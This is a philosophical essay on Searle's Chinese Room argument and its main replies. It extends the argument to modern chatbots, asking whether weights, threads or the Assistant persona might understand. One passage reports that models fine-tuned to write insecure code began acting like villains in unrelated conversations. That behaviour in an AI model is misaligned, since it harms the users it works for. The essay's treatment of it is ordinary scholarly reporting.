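Block's verdict on his table of stored conversations left open the possibility that a better program might have the right sort of processing. Searle denied this, writing that in the room he could have "any formal program you like" and would still understand nothing. A tape recorder doesn't respond to what is said to it, and Block's machine doesn't work anything out, but the man in the room can do both. If a critic objects that Schank's scripts are too crude, the programmers can send in better rules, and the man can follow those too without understanding the Chinese.

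The argument also covers programs that nobody had built in 1980. A neural network multiplies and adds numbers, which the man could do with a pencil. If the network used 10^12 parameters for each token, or piece of a word, he would have to do about 10^12 multiplications, and at one a second each token would take him more than 30,000 years. Searle's argument requires only that a person could do this in principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Sprevak has questioned even that, objecting to the assumption that any system can run any program.

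Another complaint is now out of date. In 2001 the engineer Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment because a program that could converse like a Chinese speaker was so far beyond the technology of the day as to be science fiction. He asked what we could learn from such a fanciful idea. Fluent programs are now ordinary, though a man in a room following one is still fanciful.

### The narrow argument

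The simplest way to read the thought experiment is as a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes a claim by deriving something false from it.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The first premise spells out strong AI. Its defenders hold that only the program matters, so they can't object when Searle picks a person as the hardware. Someone who replies that the program must run on a fast chip, or in a machine with cameras, has given up the claim that the program is enough. The thought experiment supports the other premise, where the word "thereby" matters because the man might learn Chinese in the room some other way, such as from a dictionary smuggled in by a friend.

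The argument is valid, but if it works, it shows only that running a program does not guarantee understanding. In 2002, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon and his co-author Stuart Eisenstadt agreed that Searle had refuted the thesis that a program must understand if it passes Turing's test. But they thought his argument did not affect the thesis that people can program a computer to understand by ordinary standards, and they claimed that some programs already did.

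Searle drew the stronger conclusion that Schank's computer understands nothing, arguing that it has nothing he lacks in the room. But a computer does have things the man lacks, such as speed and a different physical make-up. Searle's conclusion requires that none of these could produce understanding, and the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't establish that.

The most common objection is that strong AI attributes understanding to whatever system runs the program, and the man may be only a part of that system. Searle answered by having the man memorise the rules and do everything in his head.

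### Syntax is not sufficient for semantics

In *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984), Searle gave a more general argument that does not mention the room.

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself does not amount to semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
4. So programs by themselves do not amount to minds, and are not enough to produce them.

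The claim that programs are formal is close to a definition, and the earlier example of the pocket calculator illustrates it. Few people dispute that minds have contents, since someone who believes that the kettle is boiling believes something in particular. Nearly all the disagreement is about whether syntax can be sufficient for semantics.

One reason to think that rules for combining symbols can't give them meaning comes from logic. A logician who invents an artificial language first lists its symbols and the rules for combining them, then supplies an interpretation separately. The rules don't determine the interpretation. Searle wrote in 1989 that formal symbols have no meaning except what someone outside the system gives them. But a logician's symbols are inert marks on a page, while in a computer one pattern of symbols causes the next. A critic could agree that inert marks need an interpreter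 and still doubt that the symbols in a computer do.

The room answers this doubt with a case in which the symbols are in use, the program is running and the replies are good, yet the man doesn't know what any of the symbols mean. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland described the experiment's purpose as "shoring up" the premise about syntax. The general argument in turn explains why the man doesn't understand and why a better program wouldn't help, which the thought experiment alone doesn't show. But the argument also inherits any weakness in the thought experiment. If something in the room other than the man understands Chinese, the room is not an example of syntax without semantics.

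The word "formal" is also a problem. The philosopher Georges Rey pointed out that the objects a program works on can have meanings even though the program's specification leaves them out. A printer can fully describe a banknote's paper and ink without mentioning that the note is worth ten pounds, and it is still worth ten pounds. So the fact that programs are formal doesn't show that a computer's symbols are meaningless. But the example also supports Searle, because a perfect forgery fits the same description and is worth nothing, so the description isn't sufficient for the value. Rey's point is compatible with the conclusion that programs *by themselves* are not enough for meaning. The symbols could still get meaning from something else, and Rey thought they got it from their organisation together with their causal relations to the world.

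### Recipes and cakes

Several critics share Dennett's objection that a program lying on a shelf is irrelevant, since a running program is an enormously complicated physical process. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers made the point by parodying Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

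The conclusion is absurd, so the reasoning must contain a mistake. A claim can be true of the recipe on paper without being true of what happens when a cook follows it. Likewise, a program can be purely syntactic while a machine running it has properties that no string of symbols has. If Searle's general argument infers what running a program can't do directly from what a program is, it makes the same mistake.

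Searle had already replied in 1980 that when a machine runs, the formal properties of its program have no causal power except to produce the next stage of the program. The chip has other powers, such as warming the desk, but they don't belong to the program, because another machine could run the same program without them. He put it more technically in 2010. Systems are classed as running the same program regardless of what they are made of, so nothing that depends on a system's material can be credited to the program.

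Programs differ from recipes in that they don't call for any particular material. A cake recipe calls for flour and butter, and the cake crumbles because it is made of them. Chalmers's parody shows that the form of Searle's argument is bad, but a defender can say that running a program is unlike baking in the respect that matters.

A functionalist can answer that although a program doesn't specify any material, it does specify a physical organisation: which states of the machine lead to which others, given each possible input. The chip and the man with his pencil share that organisation despite being made of different stuff. Dennett described programming as a way of reorganising the dependencies between a thing's states, and thought this was "precisely what could give something a mind", though he doubted that in practice anything but an organic brain could run the right programs. So the disagreement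 is over whether understanding is like crumbliness, which depends on ingredients, or like carrying a one in addition, which any suitably arranged mechanism can do. "Syntax is not sufficient for semantics" doesn't settle this. The functionalist accepts the claim if "syntax" means marks on paper, but the claim is itself in dispute if "syntax" includes the organisation of a running machine.

Searle has a stronger argument if he returns to the room. The man is a physical system running the program, not just the program itself, so the complaint about ignoring implementation doesn't apply to him. In 1991 the American philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the man doesn't run the program at all, because in a true implementation each symbol must directly cause the next step, with nobody in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of the "zillions of criticisms" he had met, since it meant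 that the man failed to carry out the steps precisely because he set out to carry them out.

Fodor's worry has some merit, since nothing inside a computer reads the symbols or decides to obey the rules, whereas the man does both and could refuse to continue. But a clerk who adds a column of figures by rule has carried out the procedure for addition, and Turing's human chess machine would have carried out its program. Fodor would need to explain why having a person carry out the steps matters for understanding when it doesn't matter for addition or chess.

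### The magnet in the dark room

The Churchlands replied to Searle in *Scientific American* in January 1990 with a case that casts doubt on how much his example can prove. A man waves a magnet in a dark room. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces them. The man sees no light and concludes that Maxwell was wrong.

The man is mistaken. If he waves the magnet twice a second, he produces waves about 150,000 kilometres long. Visible light oscillates several hundred trillion times a second and has a wavelength of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The magnet's waves are the same kind of thing as light, but they oscillate far too slowly for eyes to detect. The Churchlands argued that Searle may have made a similar mistake when he looked at a few symbols, saw nothing like meaning in them and concluded that no amount of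 symbol handling could produce it. They agreed with him that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they thought it used the wrong kind of computation, unlike the brain's, and that the example exploits our ignorance of how understanding works.

Searle's earlier remark about causal powers suggests one answer. Electromagnetic waves are physical, and physics explains how they affect an eye, but he thinks a program has no power beyond producing its own next stage. This answer persuades only someone who already accepts his account of what running programs can do.

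A better answer is that the man with the magnet relies on his eyes, which respond only to a narrow band of frequencies, while the man in the Chinese room is reporting whether he himself understands something, which people usually judge well. Maxwell's theory also had independent support, because his equations gave a speed for electromagnetic waves that matched the measured speed of light. That match was a strong reason to distrust a test with a hand-held magnet. No theory with comparable support yet predicts that computation produces understanding. The Churchlands' example shows that Searle's verdict could be wrong, but it gives no reason to think that it is.

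### Does the room only prompt an intuition?

Block made a broader complaint in a commentary published with Searle's article. He wrote that the argument depends on "intuitions that certain entities do not think", and that good theories sometimes override intuitions. If we found that some robots belonged to the same natural kind as us, we might have to adjust our concept of understanding to include them. Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a story that draws out a reaction without giving much reason to trust it, and in 2013 he was still calling it fallacious and misleading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Steven Pinker held in 1997 that Searle was only exploring how English speakers use the word "understand". Pinker cited a science fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat.

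The aliens give us good reason to distrust our intuitions about what kinds of material can think. But Block's case against his table of conversations also depended on an intuition, though he could support it by pointing out how little the machine does. Searle can't support his intuition that way, because his example is meant to cover programs that do a great deal.

Some of Searle's claims rely on intuition more than others. His claim that the man doesn't understand Chinese relies on it very little. Suppose a slip of paper comes under the door with the Chinese for "The building is on fire, take the back stairs". The man will look up the shapes, pass back a suitable expression of thanks and stay where he is. If someone asks him in English what the last story was about, he won't know. The philosopher Larry Hauser has objected that Searle is too quick to infer that the man doesn't understand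 from the fact that he seems to himself not to, since a person might understand without being aware of it. That is possible in principle, but unconscious understanding ought to affect what the man does in a fire, and in Searle's case it doesn't.

Searle relies much more on intuition when he goes on to claim that nothing else in the room understands Chinese and that no computer running the program would either. The man can report only on his own understanding. The further claims depend largely on our finding it absurd that a man and some paper could jointly understand a language, a kind of reaction that Block and Dennett have reason to distrust.

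### Thinking slowly

The man in the room would take ages to answer, and some critics think this misleads us. In his 1987 essay "Fast Thinking", Dennett argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. An animal that takes a week to recognise a predator is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complex its processing. Dennett could therefore agree that the slow room lacks intelligence and still credit a fast computer running the same program with it. Pinker, by contrast, thought that Searle had slowed the computation until we no longer call it understanding, just as the Churchlands' man had slowed the waves until we no longer call them light.

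The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed with Dennett in 1989. He held that extreme slowness doesn't rule out thinking or consciousness. Maudlin seems to be right about meaning. Two people who play chess by post may spend a year on a game, and each still means something by every move. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't discover that we had never understood our own languages. Dennett's point is about coping with a changing environment, which "intelligence" may include, but Searle was asking about understanding.

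Pinker's suggestion is harder to dismiss because it concerns our reactions to the room rather than the room itself. We can test it by imagining the man sped up until he answers at the pace of ordinary conversation. People outside would be more inclined to say they were talking to someone who understood, but the man still wouldn't know what the characters meant. The room's slowness therefore can't explain his ignorance, though it might keep observers from noticing understanding in the system as a whole.

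### Other minds

Another common reply is that we can tell other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so if a computer behaves as well as they do, then to be consistent, we must say that it understands too. Turing had made a similar point when he warned Jefferson about solipsism.

Searle replied that the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. What he attributes to them can't be just computation and its output, because both are present in the room without any understanding. He added that a science of the mind takes for granted that minds exist and can be known, much as physics does with physical objects.

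This is correct as a matter of logic. Behaviour can be good evidence of something without being the same thing, as smoke is good evidence of fire. But the logical point doesn't settle whether an actual machine understands, which we have to judge from evidence. Critics note that we would credit fluent extraterrestrial visitors with understanding without first examining what was in their heads. Searle would accept this as a provisional judgement. He thought behaviour justifies attributing a mind until we learn that a formal program accounts for the behaviour. However, if his critics are right that running a program might be how a system understands, discovering the program would not undermine the judgement.

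Understanding could have evolved because it produced useful behaviour in our ancestors, even if a machine could produce the same behaviour without it. Birds' wings likewise evolved because they let birds fly, even though there are other ways of flying. So some critics are wrong to infer that "real" understanding should have made no difference to our evolution if nobody can detect it.

Searle's answer means he still has to explain what we attribute when we say that someone understands. By 2010 he was saying that the room had shown that a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality", and he now tied the two closely together. The original example doesn't support that link. If understanding requires consciousness, the man is well placed to report that he has no conscious grasp of Chinese. But someone who thinks a state can be about hamburgers without anyone being conscious of it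 will need to know more than what the man is aware of.

### What philosophers say about the room

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers, "Chinese room: understands or doesn't understand?" According to its *Survey Results*, 67.12 per cent accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 17.85 per cent accepted or leaned towards "understands", and 15.13 per cent gave some other answer. The percentages are out of 1,031 people and exclude another 122 who skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with it.

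Bourget and Chalmers (2023) invited 7,685 philosophers to take the survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, and 23 per cent completed it. The Chinese room was one of 60 additional questions, each put to a sixth of the participants and optional for the rest (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). A sixth is about 300 people, so most of those who answered had volunteered for extra questions. These volunteers may have been unusually interested in such puzzles, though it isn't obvious which way this would bias the result.

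The wording is a bigger problem, because it leaves unclear who or what is supposed to understand. Someone who believes the man doesn't understand but the whole system does could reasonably pick either answer, or neither. One respondent, in public answers on PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses*, chose an alternative view and wrote "Systems view". Another, in a second set of *My Survey Responses*, rejected the set-up and wrote "Not possible (combinatorial explosion)".

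At least some philosophers probably think both that the Chinese room doesn't understand and that a future machine could be conscious. When the same survey asked which groups include some conscious members, 39.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems and 26.8 per cent rejected or leaned against it. Only 3.4 per cent favoured including the AI systems of the time, two years before chatbots came into wide use. The 39.2 per cent probably overlap with the 67 per cent who favoured the view that the room doesn't understand, because the two figures add up to more than 100 and the questions drew samples of similar size.

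## The man who memorises the rule book

Searle concludes that nothing in the room understands Chinese because the man inside doesn't. But the man is part of a larger system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the boxes of Chinese characters, and many critics said that the whole system understands the story even if he doesn't. Searle named this the systems reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block, Dennett, Haugeland and Rey have all defended it. Rey compared the man to a computer's central processing unit, the chip that carries out instructions. Someone who thinks that a computer understands Chinese needn't think that this chip does. Margaret Boden argued similarly in 1988 that people understand English but it is a mistake to say that their brains do, even though people couldn't understand anything without brains.

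Searle answered by putting the whole system inside the man. The man learns the rule book by heart, along with all the characters, and does the calculations in his head. He can leave the room and work outdoors. If someone shows him the Chinese word for hamburger, he can write a suitable response without knowing that the word has anything to do with food. "If he doesn't understand, then there is no way the system could understand," Searle wrote, because the system is now just a part of him.

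Searle's memorisation argument improves on his first reaction, that nobody free of ideology could believe that a man and some bits of paper jointly understand a language. Once the man has memorised everything, the argument no longer depends on the paper seeming absurd. Moving the rules from paper to memory shouldn't destroy any understanding that was there before, so if the memorised system lacks it, the original system probably did too.

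### Can part of a man understand what he doesn't?

Searle's answer has two premises: the man doesn't understand Chinese, and the system is part of the man. These premises don't show that the system doesn't understand Chinese, because something can be true of a part without being true of the whole. For example, the captain of a cricket team may have a beard, although the team doesn't have one.

The philosopher Jack Copeland made this objection in 2002, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Parts of our brains, he said, solve tensor equations (equations about arrays of numbers) that enable us to catch cricket balls. Most people who can catch a ball don't know what a tensor is. So a process inside a man can do something the man can't, and a process inside Searle's man might understand Chinese.

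Searle could reply that the brain process solves equations only in the as-if sense in which a thermostat has opinions. That would answer the example, but his inference would still need a further premise to be valid, that if any part of a person understands a language, so does the person. We never meet an exception in ordinary life, but we also never meet anyone who has memorised a program that holds conversations in a language they don't know. The dispute between the two sides is whether the premise holds for such a person.

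Haugeland objected instead that the man who memorises the rules doesn't meet the terms of Searle's test, which was to imagine one's own mind working the way the theory describes. The man's mind works as it always did, and he uses it to carry out the steps that, according to the theory, would produce *another* mind. The theory doesn't predict that he would notice anything. Cole and Block similarly compared the case to multiple personality, with two people in one head, only one of whom speaks Chinese.

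These objections show that Searle hasn't ruled out understanding in the system. They give no reason to think that it is there.

### Squiggles and stomachs

Searle had anticipated the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the two aren't remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle".

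Searle attributes the man's knowledge of squiggles to the subsystem. The man looks at the shapes and remembers which rule to apply. If something in him did understand Chinese, there is no reason to expect that it would be thinking about the shapes of characters, just as a woman reading a newspaper doesn't know which of her neurons fire after which. The man can't say in English what the last Chinese story was about, but if someone asks in Chinese, the answer will be that a customer got a burned hamburger and left without paying.

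Searle would say that this answer is worthless as evidence. The only reason to believe in a Chinese-speaking subsystem is that the man's output would pass Turing's test, and the example was meant to decide whether passing is enough. Searle therefore said that the systems reply begs the question. This objection is fair against anyone who says that the system must understand because it answers well. It doesn't apply to a critic who says only that, to refute strong AI, Searle needs to show that nothing in the example understands Chinese, and that he has shown this only for the man.

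He also objected that the systems reply would attribute understanding to far too many things. At some level of description, his stomach processes information, with food as its input, and it could count as running any number of programs. If having an input, an output and a program in between is enough for understanding, then stomachs, hearts and livers understand things too.

A defender of strong AI can answer that the claim was only about the right program. The Chinese characters can be read as sensible answers to questions about restaurants, and that reading keeps working for new questions, much as one reading of Haugeland's strings of odd arithmetic made them all true. Nobody has found such a reading of the stomach's activity. Searle replied that any information in the characters exists only for the programmers and interpreters, who could treat his digestion as information too. That reply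 depends on his broader claim that whether something counts as computation depends on the observer. Without that claim, the stomach example shows only that some programs don't produce understanding, which everybody accepts.

Choi complains that both sides argue about who understands without defining understanding, and that defenders of the systems reply can't say where in the system the understanding is. The demand for a location seems misplaced. When a clerk adds a column of figures with pencil and paper, the addition isn't in the pencil or in any one line of the instructions. But Choi is right that "the system understands" explains little until someone describes what the system has to be like. He suggests examining the rule book, but finding out whether it contains the answers or a procedure for working them out wouldn't show whether the person following it, or the person and the book together,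 understands those answers.

### One program, two people

When Searle's article appeared in 1980, Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested a different reply, now called the virtual mind reply. On this view, what understands Chinese may be a new agent created by running the program, rather than the man or the whole system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this agent to a character in a video game. One console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and we don't conclude that the console is both clever and stupid.

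The philosopher David Cole developed the reply in the 1990s by asking whose answers come out of the room. Schank's program dealt only with questions about characters in a story. A program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle's height or breakfast. His memories and opinions play no part in producing them, and his diligence is the only trait that matters. Cole concluded that if running the program creates understanding, Searle is not the one who understands.

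Cole then imagined a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. Suppose the Chinese answers seem to come from a retired nurse who grew up in Harbin and dislikes fish, and the Korean answers from a fisherman from Busan who has eaten fish every day of his life. Neither knows the other's language. If we go by the answers, these are two different people, because some things that are true of one are false of the other. So they can't both be identical with the man, or both with the system as a whole, and there is no reason to choose one of them over the other. Cole inferred that neither is identical with the man or the system, and that minds are more abstract than the physical things that produce them.

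Cole's argument works as long as we remember that it is conditional. A playwright can also create a nurse and a fisherman who know different things, and nobody concludes that there are three minds. The two sets of answers might come from two minds, or from a program that contains two well-written characters and no mind. Cole has shown that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't help us choose between these. Tim Maudlin made the same point in 1989, writing that Searle had done nothing to exclude "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities". Chalmers, in his 1996 book, called the man a "demon" who merely helps the causal process along, and said that we can infer nothing about the system's consciousness from his.

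Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who has defended Searle since the 1980s, rejected all this as extravagant metaphysics. In a published debate of 1992, he argued that virtual minds are products of over-interpretation. We can read the program's activity as if it came from someone with a mind, but that doesn't mean there is one. He is right, as the nurse and the fisherman illustrate, but this point alone doesn't establish that there is no mind in the room. Harnad himself holds that symbols get their meaning through sensory connections to the world, which the room doesn't have.

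According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Kaernbach reported in 2005 that he had tested the virtual mind theory empirically, with negative results. It is hard to see how any such test could refute the theory. A program that a volunteer can carry out is far smaller than one that could hold a conversation. The theory's defenders don't claim that such small programs create minds, so they would expect a volunteer to report noticing no understanding.

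### Systems made of people

A system made of many people removes one source of confusion, because no single person contains the whole of it. Mickevich published his story about the students in the stadium under the name A. Dneprov, and its hero concludes from their translation that "even the most perfect simulation of machine thinking is not the thinking process itself". This is convincing partly because the students only translate a sentence, which a tourist can do with the help of a phrase book.

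Block's 1978 example is much more demanding. He imagined the whole population of China standing in for the neurons of a brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each citizen would have to stand in for roughly sixty. Each citizen has a list of phone numbers and rings them whenever his own phone rings. Nobody needs to speak, since only the pattern of calls matters, and the lists are chosen so that it matches the firing of neurons in the brain of someone who is, say, in pain. Functionalists define mental states by what they do in a system, so it seems they must say the nation is in pain, even if everyone in it feels fine. Block was mainly concerned with conscious experience, but one could also arrange the calls to match the brain of someone reading about a hamburger.

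In 2002, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued against virtual minds using a similar case, in which the people of India carry out the procedure. He found it very implausible that their doing so could produce a "disembodied 'understanding'" without affecting their own consciousness at all.

Cole had already reversed this kind of example in 1984 by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. A neuron is aware of receiving chemicals and squirting them at its neighbours. It might well find it ridiculous that this produces someone who understands English, but it would be wrong. Even if all of Cole's neurons thought in Chinese, he would still understand English and not Chinese.

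So Penrose is asking for something that we don't find even in ourselves. My neurons presumably have no experiences, and even if they did, my understanding of a sentence wouldn't have to show up in them. But I know that my neurons produce understanding, because I understand things. Nobody knows this about a nation of people making phone calls, and Cole's example can't show it. The example removes one argument against the nation having a mind, but it doesn't provide an argument in favour.

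### Which part of a chatbot would understand?

A program that answers as two different people was once imaginary, but now anyone can ask a chatbot to reply as a nurse from Harbin in one window and as a fisherman from Busan in another. If there is any understanding here, it is much less obvious what would have it than it was in the Chinese Room.

One candidate is the model itself, meaning its parameters, or weights. A file of weights is like the rule book on a shelf, since it does nothing until a machine uses it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives Chalmers's other reasons for rejecting this candidate. The model doesn't change during a conversation, as someone learning about you would, and it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits all of them.

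The hardware does not correspond to Searle's memorising man either, because no single machine has to contain the whole system that is talking to you. A data centre in Vancouver may produce one reply, another in Virginia the next and a third in Texas the one after that, and each machine usually works on many conversations at once. It is as if a new man came on shift in Searle's room for every answer, each with slips from dozens of strangers on his desk.

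That leaves things we can identify only by the conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to what he calls threads. A thread is a series of running instances of a model, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with Amazon's shopping cart. Machines around the world keep track of the cart, and none of them is the cart, but it is still there when you go to pay.

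Chalmers avoids claiming that a thread literally believes anything. He says that it has "quasi-beliefs", meaning that we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. In a passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, he admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has them. Congdon objects that much of the argument about threads would work equally well for ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. That is true, and it shows that the question of what would understand, if anything did, is separate from the question of whether it does. Chalmers may have answered the first correctly, but ELIZA's conversations also formed threads, and very few people think that ELIZA understood.

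The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks there is nobody there to identify. In a passage quoted in *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?*, he compares a chatbot to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time. Suppose your doctor offers to pass a full transcript of each appointment to the next doctor, and says this means you will always be seeing the same doctor. You wouldn't accept that, and Birch says a chatbot has no more continuity than this.

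The comparison overlooks that two machines running the same model have the same weights, whereas two doctors have different brains. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, point out that if the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions, we would be much more willing to say that the first had carried on.

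Beckmann and Butlin add that a model carries forward more than a transcript. As it processes each token, it stores lists of numbers at every layer of the network and uses them when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 per layer for each of the 100 earlier tokens, across 80 layers). Each link carries 128 numbers, which makes about eight million numbers in total, compared with a hundred tokens in the transcript.

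This is a good answer to the idea that a model starts from nothing at each step, but the figures make the difference look larger than it is. The same model can recompute those numbers from the transcript, apart from small rounding differences, so the text and the weights already determine them. But if a different model takes over halfway through, it will compute different numbers from the same text. For this reason, Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say that the conversation then has a new participant, whereas Chalmers would say that the thread continues.

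The remaining candidate is the character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic suggest that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users then interact with something roughly like a character in a story the model generates. Keeling and Street argue that such a character could have a mind even though the model has none, which is close to what Cole said about the nurse and the fisherman.

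Keeling and Street compare talking to a chatbot with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what the queen will do from what the queen wants. He can predict it equally well from what Roberta wants and how she thinks of the queen, which also covers the moments when Roberta drops the role, so he doesn't need to count the queen as a further mind. With a chatbot, they say, nobody corresponds to Roberta, because the model has no coherent psychology apart from the characters it produces. But the character isn't only in the user's imagination, unlike Wilson, the volleyball a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two users can both predict that the Assistant will refuse a request and find out whether they were right, whereas two castaways would have no reason to agree about what Wilson thinks.

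Their argument assumes interpretationism, the view that having beliefs means being a system whose behaviour we can predict well by ascribing beliefs to it. They don't claim to have shown that this view is true, but if it is, Block's table of stored conversations is a problem for them. The easiest way to predict what that machine will type is also to treat it as someone with opinions, and the machine contains no author whose psychology could explain its replies instead. The character it plays would therefore have a mind, even though the machine only looks up the character's lines.

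There is evidence that the replies of a character in a language model are connected in a way that the entries on Block's tape are not. Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments in which models given further training on the narrow task of writing insecure computer code began to behave like a villain in conversations unrelated to code. Other researchers have found patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. The character's replies therefore seem to have a common source inside the model, and Beckmann and Butlin think this makes the character a serious alternative to the conversation as the place to look for a mind. Searle could still object that the common source is one more set of symbols, and that nothing so far connects any of them to a hamburger.

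## The computer inside a robot

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, smelled or eaten one. The man in the Chinese room has seen only the Chinese characters for it, so several of Searle's early critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The program would make the robot walk about, hammer nails and eat. They said such a robot would really understand. Searle called this the robot reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boden, Dennett, Fodor, Harnad and Rey have all endorsed some version of it at one time or another.

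Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply gives up strong AI, because they concede that understanding takes more than handling symbols. Some of the reply's defenders agree. Fodor accepted in 1980 that running the same program as a brain isn't enough for having beliefs. Tim Crane wrote in 1991 that if the outside world can affect the room, meaning "might begin to get a foothold", but he added that this means conceding Searle's point about symbols. The concession is a problem only for someone defending strong AI, though. A robot is still a machine, so if a robot could mean something by "hamburger", then some machines could mean what they say.

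Searle also denied that the body would help. He put the man in a room in the robot's head. Some of the symbols that reach the man now come from the camera, perhaps as ones and zeros on a ticker tape, and some of the symbols he hands out drive the motors in the robot's arms. Nobody has told him this. He has a thicker rule book and more work, but he has learned nothing about hamburgers. Older theories of vision sometimes imagined a homunculus, a little man in the head who watches what comes in through the eyes. Searle, picturing himself as the man in the room, remarked that he would be the robot's homunculus, except that he wouldn't know what was going on. He concluded that neither he nor the robot would have any thoughts about hamburgers, and that the robot would move about only because of its wiring and program.

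This is surely correct about the man, but he is again only a part of the robot. If the robot smashed up much of Tokyo, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the man wouldn't be guilty of murder. Like Cole's nurse and fisherman, the example shows only that the man didn't wreck the city, and leaves open whether anyone else did.

The robot reply does add a causal link between symbols and things, which the systems reply lacked. Defenders of the original room couldn't easily say what made one of its symbols stand for hamburgers rather than for a move in some unknown game. In the robot, the symbol appears when a hamburger is in front of the camera, and it makes the arm reach for the plate.

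### The wrong man in the middle

Fodor defended the robot reply in a commentary published with Searle's article. He thought that a machine could have beliefs about the world if its symbols had the right causal connections to things, and that connections running through a man in the robot's head were not the right ones. Fodor said that Searle had shown that one kind of connection fails and had wrongly inferred that every kind does.

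Some causal links do seem to be the wrong kind. Suppose a surgeon looks at a horse in a field and stimulates your brain so that you have an experience just like seeing it. The horse is among the causes of your experience, but most people would say you don't see it. The man in the robot differs from the surgeon because he doesn't decide anything. If a chip replaced him, the same symbols would follow one another in the same order. Fodor admitted he couldn't say what the right connections were, so he seems to have excluded the man to avoid an awkward case.

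Searle replied to Fodor that the kind of causal link makes no difference. Suppose the symbol for egg foo yung really is causally connected to egg foo yung. The man has no way of knowing this, so the symbol remains a meaningless shape to him. If he somehow became aware of the connection, he could interpret the symbol, but that ability would come from his awareness, which is already about something, and not from the causal link alone.

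Searle can't reasonably require that a thinker know how her thoughts connect to their objects. Aristotle believed that the brain's job was to cool the blood, and he could still think about horses. Searle might answer that Aristotle at least had experiences that presented horses to him, while the man in the robot has no such experiences. This fits what he told his critics about seeing a tree, that his brain produces an experience of the tree and he could have had the same experience, with the same content, if no tree had been there. Even a brain in a vat could have all his thoughts, though most of them would be false. In 1981 Putnam argued nearly the opposite. If a brain had spent its whole existence in a vat, wired to a computer that simulated a world, its word "vat" would not refer to vats, because it had never had the right contact with any.

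Someone who agrees with Putnam can reject Searle's dilemma. A dent in wet sand is a footprint because a foot made it. Nothing further has to happen in the sand, and an identical dent made by a falling stone isn't a footprint. If a symbol is likewise about horses because it has the right causal relation to them, it doesn't need anyone to interpret it. The dilemma assumes that this view is false. But defenders of the view still have to say what the right relation is.

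### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) illustrates the difficulty with a different example. Suppose you had to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters you looked up would be defined by other characters, which you would then have to look up too. You might learn a great deal about which strings go together, but you would never reach anything except more characters. Harnad thought that learning Chinese this way as a second language would be very difficult. People who decipher ancient languages manage something like it, but they already speak a language and know what sorts of things people write about. He thought that learning Chinese this way as a *first* language would be impossible, and that a computer with nothing but symbols is in much the same position.

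Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols can have meanings of their own instead of borrowing them from people who interpret them. The standard answer, which he attributed to Fodor among others, was to connect the symbols to the world "in the right way". Harnad replied that this phrase leaves almost everything that needs explaining unexplained. If somebody connected every word in the dictionary to the right things in the world, we would hardly need the definitions. He objected in particular to the idea of a finished symbol-handling mind that needs only a camera and a few motors. Picking out horses from the patterns of light that reach an eye is hard, and he thought theories of the mind should begin with that problem.

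Harnad distinguished two things we can do when we look at horses. We can tell one horse from another and judge how alike they are. He thought a system could do this by storing copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina and measuring how well one fits over another. He called these copies iconic representations. We can also recognise that an animal is a horse and not a donkey or a mule. Copies aren't enough here, because there are endlessly many of them, and the horse-shaped ones shade gradually into the donkey-shaped ones. The system has to learn which features reliably separate horses from whatever it might confuse with them. Harnad called the result a categorical representation, and he suggested neural networks for learning it. "Horse" then becomes the name of the category the system has learned to detect.

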